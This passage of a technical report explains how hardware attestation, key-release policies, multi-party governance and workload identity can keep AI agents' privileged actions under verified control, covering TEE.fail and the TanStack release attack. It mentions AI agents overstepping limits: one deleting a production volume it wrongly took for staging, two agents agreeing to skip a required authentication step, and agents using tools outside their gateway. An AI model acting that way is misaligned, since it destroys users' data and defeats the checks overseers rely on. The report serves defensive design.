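| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial memory, plus later boot stages that extend its registers | Intel | Intel, and whoever has physical control of the server |

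With Nitro, AWS both rents out the machine and vouches for it. That is enough for a company that mainly worries about its own administrators, but it does not help a customer who wants protection from AWS. SEV-SNP and TDX move most of the trust from the cloud provider to the chip maker, although the provider still keeps the server in its building.

Some providers have begun to use outside parties for attestation. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (June 2026) reported that DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, would attest environments in Google Cloud as a neutral third party, complementing Google's own attestation. The announcement does not explain what DigiCert can observe without relying on Google, so it is unclear how independent its attestation would be.

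AWS also signs an instance identity document, which is different from an attestation document and is available to programs on the instance. It lists the account, the region, the instance's identifier and the identifier of the image the instance was launched from. It contains no measurements, so if an administrator later changes the software on the disk, the document will still list the same image. It also has no place for a verifier's nonce, so a verifier cannot tell a copy from the original. The document is useful for establishing which account a machine belongs to, but it does not show what the machine is running.

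### Releasing a key only to measured code

Attestation evidence becomes a control only when a relying party withholds something, usually a key, until the evidence passes its checks. On AWS, the Key Management Service (KMS), which stores keys and performs operations with them, can do this. Each key has a policy that specifies who may use it.

An example AWS policy for NitroTPM requires the caller to hold a particular role, which is a named set of permissions that the customer attaches to its instances. The request must also include an attestation document with specific values for PCR4 and PCR12. PCR4 must match the hash from the approved image. PCR12 must be all zeros, its starting value. Under the measured-boot formula, this means the register has received no measurement, so the boot program got no command line that could have changed its behaviour.

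Suppose the gateway has an encrypted secret and needs KMS to decrypt it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes the following exchange.

1. The instance creates a key pair and passes the public key to NitroTPM, which puts it in the attestation document beside the register values. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the document.
2. The instance sends KMS a decryption request with the encrypted secret and the document.
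3. KMS checks the caller's role, the signature on the document and the two register values.
4. If everything matches, KMS decrypts the secret and encrypts it again with the public key from the document. Only the matching private key, which the instance holds, can open the reply.

A machine passes this check only if it runs the approved image under the right role. An altered image fails because its PCR4 value differs. Stolen role credentials are not enough on their own. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* states that a request without an attestation document does not satisfy the condition. A thief who copies another machine's document gains little, because only that machine can read the reply. A customer cannot forge a document with its own certificate, since AWS accepts only documents that a Nitro Enclave or NitroTPM produced.

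In RFC 9334's terms, KMS is both the verifier and the relying party, and AWS is also the endorser. This makes the arrangement easy to set up. A service outside AWS can check the same documents, but its developers have to write or adopt code to receive, read and validate them.

The conditions have no effect if another part of the policy lets callers avoid them. If the customer does not write a policy, AWS creates one that gives the whole account full access to the key, including decryption, though AWS recommends narrowing that access. Anyone who can edit the policy can also remove the conditions, so an auditor has to examine who can edit it as well as the measurements.

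### Why signing is not on the list

KMS accepts an attestation document for five operations, which AWS lists with what each returns.

| Operation | What the attested machine receives, encrypted to its public key |
|---|---|
| Decrypt | The decrypted data |
| DeriveSharedSecret | A secret that two parties can each compute from the other's public key |
| GenerateDataKey | A new key for encrypting data |
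| GenerateDataKeyPair | The private half of a new key pair |
| GenerateRandom | Random bytes |

Sign, which makes a digital signature with a key kept inside KMS, is not among them, so a customer cannot write a policy under which KMS signs only for a machine with the right measurements. Sign was probably left out because the five operations all return something secret, which KMS can encrypt so that only the attested machine can read it, and a signature is not secret.

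An attested service that needs to sign, such as an authority that signs its decisions, therefore has to hold the signing key itself. The cleanest way to get one is to call GenerateDataKeyPair, which has KMS create a new key pair and return the public key with two encrypted copies of the private key. The attested machine can decrypt one copy immediately. The other is encrypted under a KMS key, so the service can store it and use Decrypt to recover the private key after a restart, subject to the same conditions. The example policy above would need an extra entry to allow GenerateDataKeyPair, because it covers only Decrypt, GenerateDataKey and GenerateRandom. A company could also create a signing key elsewhere, encrypt it under the KMS key and let the service decrypt it, but then whoever created it may have kept a copy.

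Both methods give up some of the protection that KMS normally offers. With Sign, the private key never leaves KMS, and the customer's activity log records each signature. With GenerateDataKeyPair, the key sits in the instance's memory. The log records the instance's measurements when it obtained the key, but not what it signed afterwards. If a flaw in the service exposes the key, a thief can use it on any machine until verifiers stop accepting it.

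A customer has to choose between a key that cannot leak from the service but that anyone with the right role can use, and a key that is released only to measured code, which must then protect it. The second seems better for an authority on an isolated machine that nobody can log in to, because the people who control the role are usually the administrators whose interference attestation is supposed to reveal.

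### After the machine has started

Attestation shows that an instance started from particular software, although AWS describes it as proof that only trusted software *is running*. If an attacker exploits a memory error to take control of the gateway while it runs, the registers keep their old values and the next quote looks normal. Images that refuse unlisted programs and allow no remote login make this attack harder. AWS publishes a sample of such an image, but the customer is responsible for configuring it properly.

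A measurement also does not show whether the code is correct, so attestation would not have saved the PocketOS database. The reference value is meaningful only if somebody has reviewed the source code and can show, through build provenance, that this source produced the image. Sokolov points out that attesting which AI model ran also requires the machine to measure the model's file, which not all deployments do.

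Updates are a more common problem because every patch to the image changes PCR4. The new version cannot get its keys until somebody adds the new PCR4 value to the policy. The policy has to accept both values while both versions are in service, and somebody must later remove the old one, or an image with a known flaw can still obtain the keys.

Customers can avoid the constant edits by using PCR7. They sign each boot program with their own certificate, make that certificate the only one the image accepts, and write a policy that checks for it. New versions signed with the same certificate then pass without any change. Old versions also pass, and AWS notes that blocking them requires a new certificate, a new policy and updated images. PCR4 is stricter because it ties the key to a single version, and it suits an authority better because the authority's code should be small and change rarely.

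### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on both Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Two other attacks from the preceding weeks, Battering RAM and WireTap, affected only machines with an older generation of memory. All three require physical access to the server. The researchers said they had extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that verifiers still classed as trusted (The Hacker News, 2025). They also showed that the stolen keys could defeat the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, so an AI workload could appear protected while running outside any TEE.

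A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak of one machine's data. Anyone who has the key can sign evidence about code that never ran, and a verifier that trusts any genuine processor from the manufacturer will accept it. A relying party can limit the damage by accepting only listed machines in buildings it has reason to trust, as Birkholz and colleagues recommend when physical possession is a concern.

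Intel and AMD both replied that such physical attacks fall outside what their products promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research does not change its earlier position. AMD took the same view of a report on SEV-SNP by Jesse De Meulemeester and others, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no plans for a mitigation. The news site SecurityWeek reports that Intel responded to Battering RAM by urging customers to protect their machines physically and pointing to an encryption feature in some of its processors that can help. The researchers behind that attack confirmed that software and firmware updates cannot fix the problem.

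Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects this defence, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat such enclaves are meant to cover. The vendors did publish their threat models, so a careful buyer could have known that physical attacks were excluded. But the main reason to choose SEV-SNP or TDX over a provider's own attestation is to avoid trusting the provider, whose staff can physically reach the server. The attacks remove much of the benefit for that purpose.

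They matter less to a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and mainly wants to keep its own administrators from altering an authority, because those administrators cannot enter the data centre. They matter more if the company keeps the authority in its own server room, which its administrators can probably enter.

### Signatures that have to last

Most attestation keys today use RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, which would let an attacker forge a manufacturer's certificates without touching a server. In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the TPM specification, published requirements for quantum-resistant TPMs. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) lists attestation keys among the elements that may need to stay secure for decades. The Trusted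 Computing Group distinguishes TPMs that already support the new algorithms from those that could be upgraded to do so, and it plans to certify those that meet the requirements.

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the US post-quantum standards are unaffected. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether attestation signatures depend on them.

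MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told those who run or supply national security systems to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because these may be impossible to update after purchase. Advances in frontier AI were among the agency's reasons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Attestation starts from the same hardware roots, though the advice does not mention it by name. A company that buys servers now for an authority it expects to run for ten years has reason to ask whether the servers' TPMs can change algorithms.

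## Running the authority on an attested machine apart from the agent

Provider-attested privilege separation combines a gateway on another host, which keeps the production credential away from the agent, with attestation, which shows what software the gateway's machine started. The agent holds no credential that allows the privileged action. A key service releases the production credential only to the gateway's code, which runs in an environment whose measurement outsiders can check.

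At PocketOS, this setup would have left no token for deleting volumes anywhere the agent could look. The agent would have had to request the deletion from an authority, and an auditor could later have checked which version of the authority handled the request.

Some recent designs run the authority apart from the agent but do not attest the machine it runs on. The broker in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) keeps the provider's credentials and gives the agent only a handle, a reference that works only through the broker. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gateway on a host for which the agent has no credentials. Kodathala tested it with 15 language models on eight attack scenarios drawn from published incidents. The fully evaluated models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks without the gateway. No attack succeeded against any model with the gateway,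 and each decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds.

In those tests, separation alone contained a misled agent. But Kodathala accepts that the design fails if an attacker fully compromises the gateway's host. Attestation partly addresses that weakness by revealing when a gateway has started altered software.

The prototype in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) consists of 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules. The researchers keep hashes of both where the agent cannot write, so they can detect any change the agent makes. An administrator who can write there could still replace the code and the hashes together. With measured boot, the hashes go into registers that the administrator cannot overwrite.

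Research on agents also uses "privilege separation" in a narrower sense. *Twin Agent* (2026), citing Provos and colleagues, applies the term to designs that split one agent into two. One half reads untrusted material, and the other can act but never sees that material directly. Both halves are language models, whereas the authority described here is ordinary code.

### Attesting the authority or the agent

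A company could attest the agent's machine instead of the authority's, or attest both, but the results differ. As Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) explain in *Who Governs the Machine?*, knowing the code amounts to knowing the behaviour if the code is fixed and runs deterministically. An agent does not meet that condition, because its actions emerge from a reasoning process that nobody can fully specify when the machine takes the measurement. An authority that applies 17 written rules comes much closer to meeting it.

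Attesting the agent can still be useful, for example to check whether the company ran the model it claimed to run. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the Trusted Agent Platform, a research system by Bodea and colleagues that runs several agents in one confidential virtual machine and extends the machine's protection to the graphics processor. The platform attaches a record to each action, linking the output to the attested agent, its input and the policy decision.

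Neither kind of attestation shows that anyone authorised an action. Sokolov therefore proposes giving each action two verdicts, one on whether it had valid authorisation and one on whether the machine matched its reference values. The most interesting failure is an action that looks authorised in the log but came from a machine whose measurements do not match, because nobody could detect this from the log alone.

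The check has to run outside the model. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents agreed to skip an authentication step their policy required. They conclude that deterministic components have to enforce such steps.

### Four premises

The argument for an attested authority rests on four premises:

1. The authority is running the code that people reviewed.
2. Only that code can use the key that permits privileged actions.
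3. The agent cannot alter the code or the rules for releasing the key.
4. The production system accepts no privileged action without that key.

If all four are true, reviewed code permitted every privileged action that reached production. Each premise has a case that strains it.

Code that people have reviewed can still contain a bug. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a verifier in their own system checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Attestation would probably have shown the expected measurements throughout, because nobody had tampered with anything. They trace the mistake to a status signal that meant only that no failure had occurred, which is also true of an unconnected component. A company can guard against this by regularly sending its authority a request that it must refuse.

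In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues expect faulty or malicious code inside the TEE to cause trouble more often than corrupt hardware. They also note that people still find critical flaws in code many years after it is first deployed. Keeping the authority small makes such flaws easier to find.

The second premise depends on the key's policy. AWS's example policy for Nitro Enclaves requires the image's hash and six registers to match but, like the NitroTPM policy, does not restrict who can edit the policy itself. An administrator can make the premise false, without changing the authority, by adding a statement that lets a different program use the key.

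The third premise fails if the agent has merge rights in the authority's repository or a cloud role that can edit the key policy. Even without these, the agent writes the request. It might say that a production volume belongs to staging, as the PocketOS agent wrongly guessed. The measured code would then apply the correct rule to false information and permit the deletion. The authority should therefore take only the volume's identifier from the agent, and look up the environment and the state of the backups itself.

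Kodathala's gateway does this for the user's identity. Each user message carries a code computed with that user's secret key, and the gateway links every tool call to the most recent message it has verified. If text planted in a document claims to come from the system's owner, the claim has no effect. The protection is weaker when planted text leads the agent to misuse the active user's permissions, because only the rules for that user then limit the damage.

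The last premise is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that something does not exist. One forgotten credential, like the token at PocketOS, makes it false. In Kodathala's tests with two agent runtimes, models used tools left enabled outside the gateway and never consulted it. Such leftovers are common; Ganesan cites GitGuardian's count of 28.65 million secrets newly leaked on public GitHub in 2025.

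Evidence about the authority's machine cannot show whether a second credential exists elsewhere. The company has to list every account, token and emergency login that the production system allows to delete a volume, and remove that permission from all but the authority. An administrator could later grant the permission again, so the people who control production permissions matter as much as those who control the key policy.

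### The administrator regress

Somebody has to be able to update the authority, and whoever can update it can also replace it. Attestation stops an administrator from quietly running different code, because the key service would not release the key to that code. But the administrator can first change the key policy, which determines which measurements the service accepts. If the company puts another control over the policy, whoever administers that control can bypass it in the same way.

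When a customer creates a key on AWS, AWS checks that its creator will also have PutKeyPolicy, the permission to change the key's policy, so that someone can always manage the key. By default, then, at least one party can admit a new image alone. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* also warns that if the key's policy lets the account's general access rules govern the key, anyone who administers those rules can grant access without the attestation condition. The AWS default policy lets those rules govern the key.

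A company can remove that statement and give PutKeyPolicy to very few people. It could also try to freeze the policy. AWS lets customers skip the safety check when they create a key or change its policy, and its documentation says administrators can forbid others from skipping it. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has an explicit setting for this on keys that it releases to attested machines. According to Microsoft's *az keyvault key*, customers can change a release policy by default, but nobody can change it once a customer marks it immutable.

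Freezing the policy creates a problem with updates. If the frozen policy accepts only one image, a corrected version can never get the key. The company then has to create a new key and configure production to accept it, and whoever does that could instead make production accept a key of their own. If the policy accepts any image signed with a particular certificate, corrected versions can get the key, but so can anything else the holder of the signing key signs. In both cases, one person may still be able to replace the authority.

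#### Requiring several people

A better way to stop one person acting alone is to require several people to approve the change, and to have measured code count their votes. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) does this. It runs a service across several TEEs that share a ledger, a record that the service can add to but not rewrite. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* describes the procedure. Any member can submit a proposal, and each member can vote on it once. The service applies a set of rules called the constitution to determine whether the votes are sufficient, then carries out an accepted proposal itself. Members sign their requests, and the ledger records all votes in readable form.

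The service's list of trusted measurements is subject to the same procedure. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* lists proposals that members use to add and remove trusted measurements and container policies when they upgrade the service's code.

Suppose a company gives voting keys to three people in different teams and requires two votes. An engineer proposes the measurement of a new gateway image. A colleague rebuilds the image from the reviewed source, gets the same measurement and votes for it. The engineer could not have admitted the image alone, even with full administrator rights over the machines. The same rule in an ordinary deployment pipeline would be weaker, because the pipeline's administrator could switch it off.

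Two members can still conspire, and one person who obtains two voting keys can act as both. A member might also vote without building the new version. Changing the constitution needs to take at least as many votes as approving a new measurement. Otherwise, an engineer could first lower the number of votes a measurement needs. If a coding agent wrote the new version, neither the agent nor any program it controls should have a vote.

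Voting also delays the response to a serious flaw in the authority. A sensible compromise would let one person withdraw a measurement immediately but require two people to add one. A withdrawal could stop the authority from working, but it would not let anyone run new code.

#### Leaving a public record

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues accept that some updates have to go out before every customer has reviewed them, because cloud services often change weekly and security patches are urgent. They propose a Code Transparency Service, a public ledger of all the code that the operators of an attested service endorse.

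For a new gateway image, the company signs a claim endorsing the image's hash and sends the claim to the transparency service. The service checks the claim against its policy, adds it to the ledger and returns a receipt. A client connecting to the gateway then checks that the attested hash matches the signed claim and that the claim has a valid receipt. The policy can also require further safeguards, for example a build inside a TEE or a copy of the source stored outside the company's control. Receipts can also show that a claim was still the latest one a day earlier, which prevents an administrator from reverting unnoticed to an old version with a known flaw.

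An administrator who holds the company's signing key can still publish a malicious version, but clients will refuse it unless it appears in the ledger, where it remains as signed evidence of who endorsed it. That record deters people who expect an audit. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) makes the similarly limited claim that openness lets more people find problems sooner, while noting that serious flaws have also turned up in open-source software.

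The regress also applies to the ledger, since somebody has to run it. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues built their prototype on CCF, recorded its code in its own ledger and required a vote to change its governance. Their regress therefore ends with a group of people and a record that outsiders can check. The prototype is fast enough, since it registers 1,550 claims per second and an authority might need one a month. But a record can't restore deleted data, so for actions that can't be undone, a company has good reason to require the votes before a new version of the authority gets the key, and to use the ledger to check on the voters.

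### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, applies the separation to the agent's own credentials. In this design, which has not yet been built, an agent on a laptop or in the cloud would hold no keys. A separate program, the authenticator, would keep them in secure hardware and sign requests for the agent.

The authenticator creates a different key pair for each agent and each service, so a key for a code repository is useless at a cloud provider. The agent's runtime takes the service's address from the live connection and includes it in the data to be signed. The model's output can trigger a request for an action, but it cannot set the address for which the signature is valid. An agent tricked into contacting an attacker's server has no key for that server, and a signature captured there does not work anywhere else.

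A person sets the agent's limits in a *mandate*, a statement that specifies the agent's key, the services and actions it may use, the actions that need fresh approval each time, the minimum assurance level, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry time. The person signs the mandate with a passkey, a key pair on their own device that signs after a touch, PIN or biometric check. An agent that may delegate can only pass on a narrower mandate than its own.

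The assurance level summarises how well the hardware protects the keys, so that services do not have to understand every manufacturer's format.

| Level | Protection of the keys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software only | A key in an ordinary file |
| AL1 | A platform's key store without hardware isolation, or only a short-lived credential that a cloud platform issues to a running program | A cloud workload without secure hardware |
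| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, but no isolation of the host's other software | A laptop with a TPM |
| AL3 | A TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with the runtime measured | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX or AWS Nitro Enclaves |

An agent might push code and occasionally publish a package. For a push, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs. If the mandate requires approval for publishing, the authenticator also sends a summary to the person's device, and the person's signature covers that one action. The service then checks the agent's key, the address, the freshness of its challenge, the signature, the mandate, the assurance level and any required approval. It also checks that a counter has risen since the last request, because one that hasn't suggests that somebody has copied the key. If everything passes, the service issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's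 key.

The authenticator writes a record of each request it signs or refuses, using a key the agent cannot use. It chains the records with hashes, as Oswal and Cadeddu's log does, and sends the latest hash to the service with every request, so services have independent evidence of the records' order. An administrator can stop the authenticator, but the records will show a gap.

Ganesan fits the design to existing systems, including OAuth, git, SSH and the Model Context Protocol, because few services would adopt an entirely new system. For services that support none of the required mechanisms, the authenticator can fetch an older kind of token and keep it away from the model, but it then records the action at AL1 or lower.

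Ganesan judges that the authenticator would have blocked three of the five incidents described earlier and contained the other two, but no performance measurements, user studies or formal proof support this.

Only AL3 provides evidence about the running code. At AL2, the service cannot determine which program on the laptop asked for the signature, and Ganesan treats an attacker with administrator rights there as out of scope. In the cloud, the authenticator gets its keys only if the environment's measurement matches an expected value, so a company that adopted the design would still have to decide who may change that value. AL3 also measures the runtime that launches the agent, which helps detect a modified image but does not improve the model's decisions about what to request.

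### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built and evaluated a working system that uses attestation to let users of somebody else's agent confirm that its developer ran the advertised safety filter. The developer puts a public program containing the filter into an AWS Nitro Enclave, which measures it. The developer's private agent then loads inside that program, which passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through the filter.

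For an input *x* and a response *r*, the program computes

*d* = H(*x*, *r*)

and asks the enclave for a signed document that contains *d* and the program's measurement. The user computes the expected measurement from the public source code, computes *d* from the conversation, and compares both with the document. Jin and colleagues tested this by altering the filter's code, the signed document and the response. Verification caught all 10 changes to the code and all 100 changes of each of the other two kinds.

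The experiments used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. Running the filter or the agent in the enclave took 25% to 38% longer than running it outside. Producing the signed document took 97.8 milliseconds and checking it took 5.1. The hourly price rose from $0.0104 for a small ordinary instance to $0.192 for one large enough to hold the enclave in memory, about 18 times as much. The increase could matter for a chat service with many instances, but a single authority that decides on deletions would cost less than $1,700 a year, and the extra tenth of a second would not be noticeable.

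The accuracy of the filter is a different matter. The team used Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content. On a set of real conversations, 59% of the messages it marked as unsafe were unsafe (its precision), and it caught 54% of the unsafe ones (its recall). The usual combined score, F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. The enclave could prove that the filter had run on a particular message, and the filter would still have missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. Jin and colleagues say explicitly that proof of execution is not proof of safety.

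An authority has the same limitation whether it uses a model or written rules. If it asks a model whether a deletion looks safe, a valid attestation shows only that it asked. In this experiment the filter's model ran at an outside provider, so the measurement covered only the code that called the model. Written rules are easier to check, but they also make mistakes. In a banking test, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven payments and other calls that served an attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

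Proof-of-Guardrail also shows why the agent should run outside the enclave. Its agent runs in the same enclave as the filter, but the enclave does not measure the agent. If a flaw in the measured program let the agent run commands in the enclave, the agent could bypass the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, from the developer. An authority that runs apart from the agent avoids this risk because it receives only requests.

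### Attesting behaviour

Some researchers use "attestation" for evidence about what an agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for scientific computing clusters where many users share machines and storage. Its evidence comes from monitoring software on each machine and does not show which code the machine started.

Each agent gets a profile that sets which files, network addresses and tools it may use for its task, how much data it may move and how it may share data with other agents. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the agent's file accesses, connections and program launches, and sends a signed summary every second. A central verifier compares the summaries with the profile. If the agent breaks its limits, the cluster can slow it down, cut off its access to storage or stop its job.

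In the tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. It raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, which is a small sample. In a simulation without its optional list of known attack patterns, it caught three of the four.

Li, Niu and colleagues assume that the kernel, the monitor and the cluster's scheduler are trustworthy, so an administrator who controls them could falsify the evidence. Attesting those components could support part of that assumption. The system also permits anything the profile fails to exclude.

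Most importantly, AEGIS reacts after an agent's first forbidden step. This can limit a data theft that takes minutes. But at PocketOS, a single request deleted the volume, so such a monitor could have stopped only the agent's later actions.

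## Identifying the pipeline or workload that asks

Attesting the authority's machine does not show the authority who is sending it requests. Railway's interface, for example, could not distinguish an agent from a person or a deployment job. A platform that runs programs can supply part of that information because it keeps its own record of what it started and where. It can use that record to give a running program a workload identity, a short-lived credential that reflects where and how the program runs. The program then doesn't need a long-lived secret stored in a file, where an agent could find it.

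### Tokens for deployment jobs

Many companies deploy through continuous integration (CI), a service that runs a fixed series of steps, called a workflow, when somebody changes the code. Each run of a workflow consists of one or more jobs. A deployment job needs access to production, which developers traditionally provided by storing a cloud key in the CI platform's settings. The newer method uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that also lets people sign in to a website with an account from another company.

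Suppose a car rental company keeps the code for its booking system on GitHub and deploys it to AWS with GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service.

1. The job asks GitHub for a token intended for AWS.
2. GitHub looks up its own record of the job, writes the details into a token as a list of claims, and signs it. The token expires within minutes.
3. The job sends the token to AWS.
4. AWS verifies GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient. It then compares the claims with a trust rule that the company wrote beforehand.
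5. If the claims match, AWS returns credentials for a role. These typically expire after an hour.

Four of the claims matter most here.

| Claim | Value in the example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | rentals/booking | The project that the job belongs to |
| Branch | main | The line of development the job ran from |
| Workflow | deploy.yml | The file that lists the job's steps |
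| Environment | production | The deployment target, for which the repository's owners can set conditions such as allowed branches |

A good trust rule for the production role requires all four values. If somebody starts the same workflow from a branch called "test", GitHub still issues a genuine token, but AWS refuses it because the branch doesn't match the rule.

A company can easily write a weaker rule by accident. Many rules check only the subject, a single claim that combines several details. When a job uses an environment, GitHub's default subject contains the repository and the environment but not the branch. A rule that checks only the subject therefore accepts the job from any branch, unless the company has restricted the environment to the main branch in GitHub's settings.

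A rule that accepts every repository under the company's name is too loose. A coding agent with permission to push a draft branch to the documentation repository could add a workflow that requests the production role, and AWS would grant the role before anyone had reviewed the branch. Checking only that GitHub signed the token would be even worse, because GitHub signs tokens for all its customers and the rule would accept jobs from any of them.

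Anyone who can edit the trust rule can let in another pipeline, so the rule needs as much protection as the key policies that govern an attested authority.

### Programs outside a pipeline

Long-running services need identities too. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming programs and giving them credentials. The SPIRE software implements it with a central server and a helper program on each machine. SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, although it involves no AI.

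SPIRE issues an identity in two stages. In the first, *node attestation*, the helper shows the server which machine it is on. On AWS, it can do this by sending the instance identity document. The server accepts that document only once for each instance, so a second machine can't join later with a copy.

In *workload attestation*, a program on the machine requests an identity from the helper over a local connection. The helper uses the operating system to identify the process at the other end and collects facts about it, such as its user account, container image or service account. If these facts match an entry an administrator has registered, the program receives a certificate or token containing its SPIFFE ID. The ID consists of the company's trust domain and a path, for example rentals.example and /production/migrator. The credential is short-lived, and the helper renews it automatically.

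In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe SPIFFE as widely deployed and mature, and recommend giving agents this kind of identity.

"Attestation" has a weaker meaning in SPIRE than in measured boot, where the evidence comes from hashes that later software cannot rewrite. SPIRE's helper only reports information from the operating system. An administrator who controls the operating system can make a different program look like the registered one, and the server cannot detect the substitution. SPIRE can use a TPM to identify the machine, but this alone does not show which software the machine started.

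The facts in the entry also determine how specific the identity is. If an entry matches only a user account, every program running under that account gets the same identity, including any command a coding agent runs there.

In March 2026, the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues used "agent attestation" for everything from hardware evidence to "operator assertions", which are just statements by whoever runs the agent. By July they had renamed the process "posture assessment". The new name is better because a relying party that sees "attestation" may assume it is based on a hardware measurement.

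### Provenance statements and admission checks

A job's token identifies a pipeline while the job is running. A provenance statement keeps similar information for later, as a signed record of how, where and from what source a pipeline built a piece of software. An attested authority also needs a provenance statement, to link its measured image to reviewed source code.

Software attestations usually use the format from in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps of software production. An in-toto statement has a subject, which gives the software's digest, and a predicate, which contains the claims about the software. For a build, the predicate lists the builder, the source revision and the build parameters.

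Signing the statement with a key stored in the CI platform's settings would add another long-lived secret. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids this by using the job's OIDC token. The job creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the key to the repository and workflow. The job signs the statement and discards the private key. A public log records the signature and its time, so a verifier can confirm months later that the job signed while the certificate was valid.

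An admission check uses such statements to decide which software may start. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, has a component that examines each request to start a container and can refuse it. The component finds the statement that matches the image's digest, verifies the signature, and compares the repository, workflow and builder with the values the company expects. This comparison is essential because anyone can build malware in their own repository and get a valid statement that accurately names that repository.

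This check would stop an agent from deploying a program it had built on a laptop, even if the agent held a credential for starting containers. It would not stop a request to delete a volume, because a deletion starts no new software.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that grades these guarantees. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and introduced a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). The older Build Track covers how a platform turns the code into software. At Build Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and authenticates the provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot influence another and a build's steps cannot reach the platform's signing secrets.

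SLSA's *Source* sets Level 4 as the Source Track's highest level and requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch at that level, so that nobody can alter the software alone. Because the reviewers must be people, an agent's review should not count. But an agent that works through a developer's account could appear to be one of the two reviewers.

SLSA is also drafting a Build Environment track, which would add hardware measurement. SLSA's *Current activities* describes requirements to compare the build machine's initial state with known good values and to run the platform on hardware that supports attestation. A verifier would then have both the provenance and evidence about the machine that produced it.

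### The TanStack releases

A pipeline identity proves which workflow ran and from which repository and revision, but not that the workflow's inputs were sound or that anyone wanted the result. An attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, clearly showed the difference.

TanStack published its packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, using npm's trusted publishing feature. This feature accepts an OIDC token from a named workflow, so there was no stored publishing token to steal. This was recommended practice. In 2025, after a series of attacks, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* had listed trusted publishing as one of three methods that npm would continue to allow. The others were publishing from a developer's machine with two-factor authentication and using tokens that last at most seven days. TanStack's trust rule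 was also reasonably tight, since it named the repository, the release workflow and the main branch.

On 11 May, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains that the attacker ran their own code inside the release job and used the job's identity to publish. The attacker stole no npm token, and OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that nobody had modified the release workflow. The malware collected cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials from machines that installed it and used them to infect other packages. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath.

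The malicious packages passed every identity check because the identity was genuine. They carried valid provenance statements with the correct repository, workflow and branch. SLSA (2026) acknowledges that they would have passed even a check for the expected builder.

The attacker's code had broken the tests, so both workflow runs skipped their publishing step and failed, yet npm received new packages while they were running. SLSA points out that an alert on this combination would have caught the attack within minutes, but that standard tools for checking provenance ignore whether a run succeeded. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outside researchers about 20 minutes after the packages appeared. It regards the broken tests as luck, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

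The SLSA project says that npm's provenance reaches only SLSA Build Level 2, not Level 3 as several news reports stated, and that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked this attack. The project is defending its own standard, but the attack did depend on a lack of the isolation that Level 3 requires. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, however, developers currently have to build through a shared workflow instead of their own, which shifts trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. An isolated platform will also still build malicious source code.

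Two-person review of the source would not have caught the malicious code, because it never entered the main branch. The changes that started the two release jobs were ordinary fixes. Review might have helped earlier, because the attack began with an unsafe setting in a workflow that TanStack had not audited.

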